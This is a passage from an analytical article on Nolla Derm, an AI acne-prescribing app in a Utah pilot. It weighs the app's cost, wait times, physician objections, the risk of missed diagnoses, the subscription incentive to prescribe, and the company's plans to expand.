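| Intermountain Health | Pharmacist | $39 to $78 | $106 to $145 |
| Miiskin | Dermatologist | $59 + $39 = $98 | $165 |
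| Curology | Dermatology provider | 12 × $29.95 = $359 | $359 (own formula included) |
| Dermatologist's office | Dermatologist | $150 to $600 | $217 to $667 |

Nolla Derm is much cheaper than an uninsured office visit but costs about the same as Intermountain's service. Someone who subscribes for three months, long enough to tell whether a cream works, pays Nolla $15. By the eighth month, the total fees exceed the price of one Intermountain consultation. If the full rate is $9.99 a month, a year would cost $120, and both Intermountain and Miiskin would be cheaper.

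The choice of pharmacy can affect what a patient pays far more than any of these fees. Amazon lists the retail price of the same tretinoin as $343.20, or about $522 a year. The difference between the two drug prices is more than seven times Nolla's annual subscription.

### The wait for a dermatologist

In its 2025 launch release, Nolla Health said Americans wait an average of 36 days to see a dermatologist. That figure closely matches a 2025 survey by AMN Healthcare, a medical staffing company, whose researchers called practices in 15 large metropolitan areas. None of those areas was in Utah, and the callers asked for a routine skin cancer check. The survey is decent evidence that dermatologists in big cities are busy, but much weaker evidence of how long someone in rural Utah waits for help with acne.

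Utah's officials cite shortages in health care generally. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, told KSL that Utah has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Access, rural healthcare and work retention are priorities* (2026), Boyd named better access as one of the office's priorities. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, told Fortune in January that the state hoped to learn where AI could make low-risk care cheaper and easier to get. John Poelman of the One Utah Health Collaborative made a similar argument about Doctronic to FOX 13, citing how rural the state is.

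In arguing for Legion Health's psychiatry pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that most counties have an official shortage of mental health providers and that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care. Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have offered a comparable figure for dermatology in Utah.

Mild and moderate acne often doesn't need a dermatologist. Family doctors, pediatricians and, at Intermountain, pharmacists also treat it, so without Nolla, most of its customers would face a shorter delay than the wait for a dermatologist.

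### How much of the advantage comes from AI prescribing

Most of the app's advantage over an office visit comes from remote care, which already exists. Curai Health's *Acne treatment sent to your pharmacy* advertises that a clinician will review a patient's answers within 60 minutes, usually without a live conversation, and that patients pay only for their medication. At that speed, the wait falls from 36 days to one hour, and a human still writes the prescription. Cutting it further to 15 minutes hardly matters with a drug that takes two or three months to work. In the pilot's first stage, Nolla's patients still have to wait for two physicians.

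Amazon also uses AI but does not let it prescribe. Patients complete a check-in with software called Health AI and then discuss the problem with a human provider.

Nolla claimed in its launch release that its software had cut clinicians' time per patient in Norway by a factor of ten. If that meant cutting a 15-minute appointment to 90 seconds, removing the clinician altogether would save only another 90 seconds, worth $3.75 at $150 an hour. A company charging $4.99 a month would gain a lot from that saving, but it is small compared with the $150 visit a patient might otherwise pay for.

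AI prescribing could still make a real difference on a large scale if very cheap treatment reached people who now do nothing about their acne. That would fulfill Wenus's hope, quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, of helping people "get care they otherwise would not receive". The company also estimates that one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert". But apps with human prescribers can serve those areas too, so the argument depends on whether AI makes the service cheap or plentiful enough to attract people whom those apps don't.

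Fadul, Nolla's medical advisor, made a related argument about dermatologists' time, asking KSL whether a patient with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, would want dermatologists "busy seeing a lot of basic acne cases". The argument is reasonable, but it applies only to patients who would otherwise have seen a dermatologist. If 50 of the pilot's first 500 patients would each have had a 15-minute dermatology appointment, the app would free about 12 hours of specialists' time. Nolla could test both arguments by asking new subscribers what they would have done without the app.

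Intermountain's acne service also complicates its role as one of the state's outside evaluators, because the service competes with Nolla Derm at a similar price. University of Utah Health, another evaluator, might be a better choice to assess the app.

### The American Medical Association's line

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organization, argues that tools like Nolla's shouldn't practice medicine autonomously. This comes from a paraphrase in the Ground News summary, but it is consistent with the AMA's published position. In January, when Axios covered Doctronic, Whyte also commented on AI prescribing without physicians' input.

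The American Medical Association (AMA) press release *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI that supports health care from the practice of medicine. In a companion article, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA answers "Not AI". According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, the AMA objected to Doctronic on the grounds that the AI lacks the full clinical context and accountability to make its decisions independently, and should support physicians, not replace them.

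The first stage of Nolla's pilot is on the permitted side of that line, since physicians approve every prescription. The second stage crosses it.

Nolla has a fairly good reply to the objection about accountability. A physician's name is on each prescription, and the company can't disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. These terms are binding, but no Nolla patient has yet tested them with a serious claim.

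The objection about context applies to much of remote medicine. Curai's clinicians also start from a questionnaire and, like Nolla's software, can't press on a lump. But they can ask for a chat or a video visit when an answer seems odd. Nolla's software can also hand over a case, but only if its rules or its own uncertainty trigger a handover.

The AMA also has a professional interest in the outcome because it represents physicians, and it has long campaigned against letting nurse practitioners and pharmacists practice more independently. Its objection may still be right, but this is a reason to ask whether the AMA is concerned about the quality of the decision or about whether a physician makes it.

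According to Sunil, experts including Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania physician who criticized Doctronic's pilot, don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing. They want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Nolla hasn't published evidence that its software comes close to that standard. A new doctor practices under supervision for years before prescribing alone, while Nolla's software could do so after 100 supervised patients.

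In writing about Doctronic, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that software should not refill prescriptions autonomously and that the term "AI doctor" "misleads consumers and debases the meaning of the word". Wenus used the same term for Nolla. A customer who takes it literally might expect the app to notice any skin problem, but Utah has authorized it to treat only one.

The American Academy of Dermatology, pharmacists' organizations and patient groups have apparently taken no public position on the pilot. It is unclear where Utah's physicians stand. Most members of the state's medical licensing board wanted Doctronic's pilot suspended, but Boyd told KSL that board members helped develop Nolla's. Their participation probably improved the plan, but it doesn't mean they endorsed it.

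### Missed diagnoses

Critics worry that software will miss a condition that a doctor would catch. Nolla replies that the app hands difficult cases to clinicians, that patients can message a physician at any time, and that the company tested the system before launch.

The contract makes the handover rules binding. It is still unknown whether they work, and the app would not hand over a case that it misdiagnosed with high confidence.

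Physician messaging covers some of that gap, but only for patients who realize something is wrong. Messaging also costs Nolla money and brings in no extra revenue, so the company will be under some pressure to keep answers short or slow if subscriber numbers grow. The state could check for this by asking for response times in the monthly reports.

On testing, Fadul told KSL that Nolla had run "10,000 plus cases" before the launch and that the system had "already been tested out". If the company's 96% agreement figure comes from those cases, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point, so chance can hardly explain the result. There would also have been up to 400 disagreements. Nolla has not published how many of these were harmless differences of opinion and how many were missed diagnoses, so outsiders have to take Fadul's reply on trust.

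### The incentive to prescribe

A subscription business makes money by keeping customers, and a customer who pays for acne treatment but gets no prescription is likely to cancel. Members of the licensing board warned about financial motives when they objected to Doctronic, and the same concern applies to Nolla, although the sums are small.

Many people with mild acne could start with over-the-counter benzoyl peroxide or adapalene. Intermountain's pharmacists may recommend those products, and the hospital system collects its $39 whether or not they prescribe anything. Nolla has more reason than Intermountain to find a prescription "appropriate" and to renew it.

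Curology, which uses human prescribers, has the same incentive because it also sells by subscription. But a human prescriber can refuse to do what a company wants and risks losing a license by writing bad prescriptions, while software applies whatever threshold the company sets to every patient at once.

Nolla's preapproved treatment plans only partly address this objection, because they limit which drugs the software can prescribe but don't prevent it from prescribing to someone who doesn't need a prescription.

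Audits could detect that if auditors compared the share of subscribers who get a prescription with the share who would get one from independent doctors. Boyd told KSL that the monthly reports cover "things like the number of patients that they've served" and their outcomes, which wouldn't be enough for that comparison. The contract lets vetted auditors examine patient-level data, but no audit of Nolla's prescribing has been published, so this protection is still unproven. In the meantime, the likely harm is modest, amounting to a few dollars and some dry skin. Unnecessary antibiotic creams are the main exception, since resistant bacteria can spread to other people.

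### Plans beyond acne

Nolla plans to expand beyond acne creams. Fadul told KSL that the company is exploring birth control and that AI shows promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza, and in radiology. In its 2025 release, Nolla had already promised a series of apps for other conditions. Its lead investor, General Catalyst, described the goal as "a fully automated care experience".

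Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who reviewed Doctronic's pilot, considers most of the pilot's drugs low-risk, but she warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare than we originally envisioned". Utah's record supports her warning, since the state went from renewals of common drugs to renewals of psychiatric drugs, and then to first prescriptions, within about a year of signing Doctronic's agreement.

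Nolla can reply that it can't expand alone, because every party to the Utah Department of Commerce's contract must sign any change. This is a strong answer to the fear that the company will quietly add drugs, but it does much less to address Mello's concern that officials will keep agreeing to changes. One of the state bodies that must sign exists partly to try out new uses of AI.

The proposed uses differ a lot in risk. Birth control may be the easiest, because Utah already lets pharmacists dispense contraceptive pills under a standing order after a questionnaire. But combined pills can cause blood clots, and the patient needs a blood pressure reading that no face scan can provide. A urinary infection can spread to the kidneys within days, so a wrong decision about one would do more harm than a poorly chosen acne cream.

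Influenza is the one condition on the list for which a prescription within minutes could clearly help. Antiviral drugs work best when patients start them within 48 hours of the first symptoms, and a service that takes a day or two to answer could use up most of that time.

Good results with acne would be weak evidence for any of these. Utah has already accepted this reasoning for Doctronic, which must prove itself separately with each group of drugs. If the state required the same of Nolla for every new condition, the company could answer the fear of expansion much better than it can by pointing to a signature requirement.
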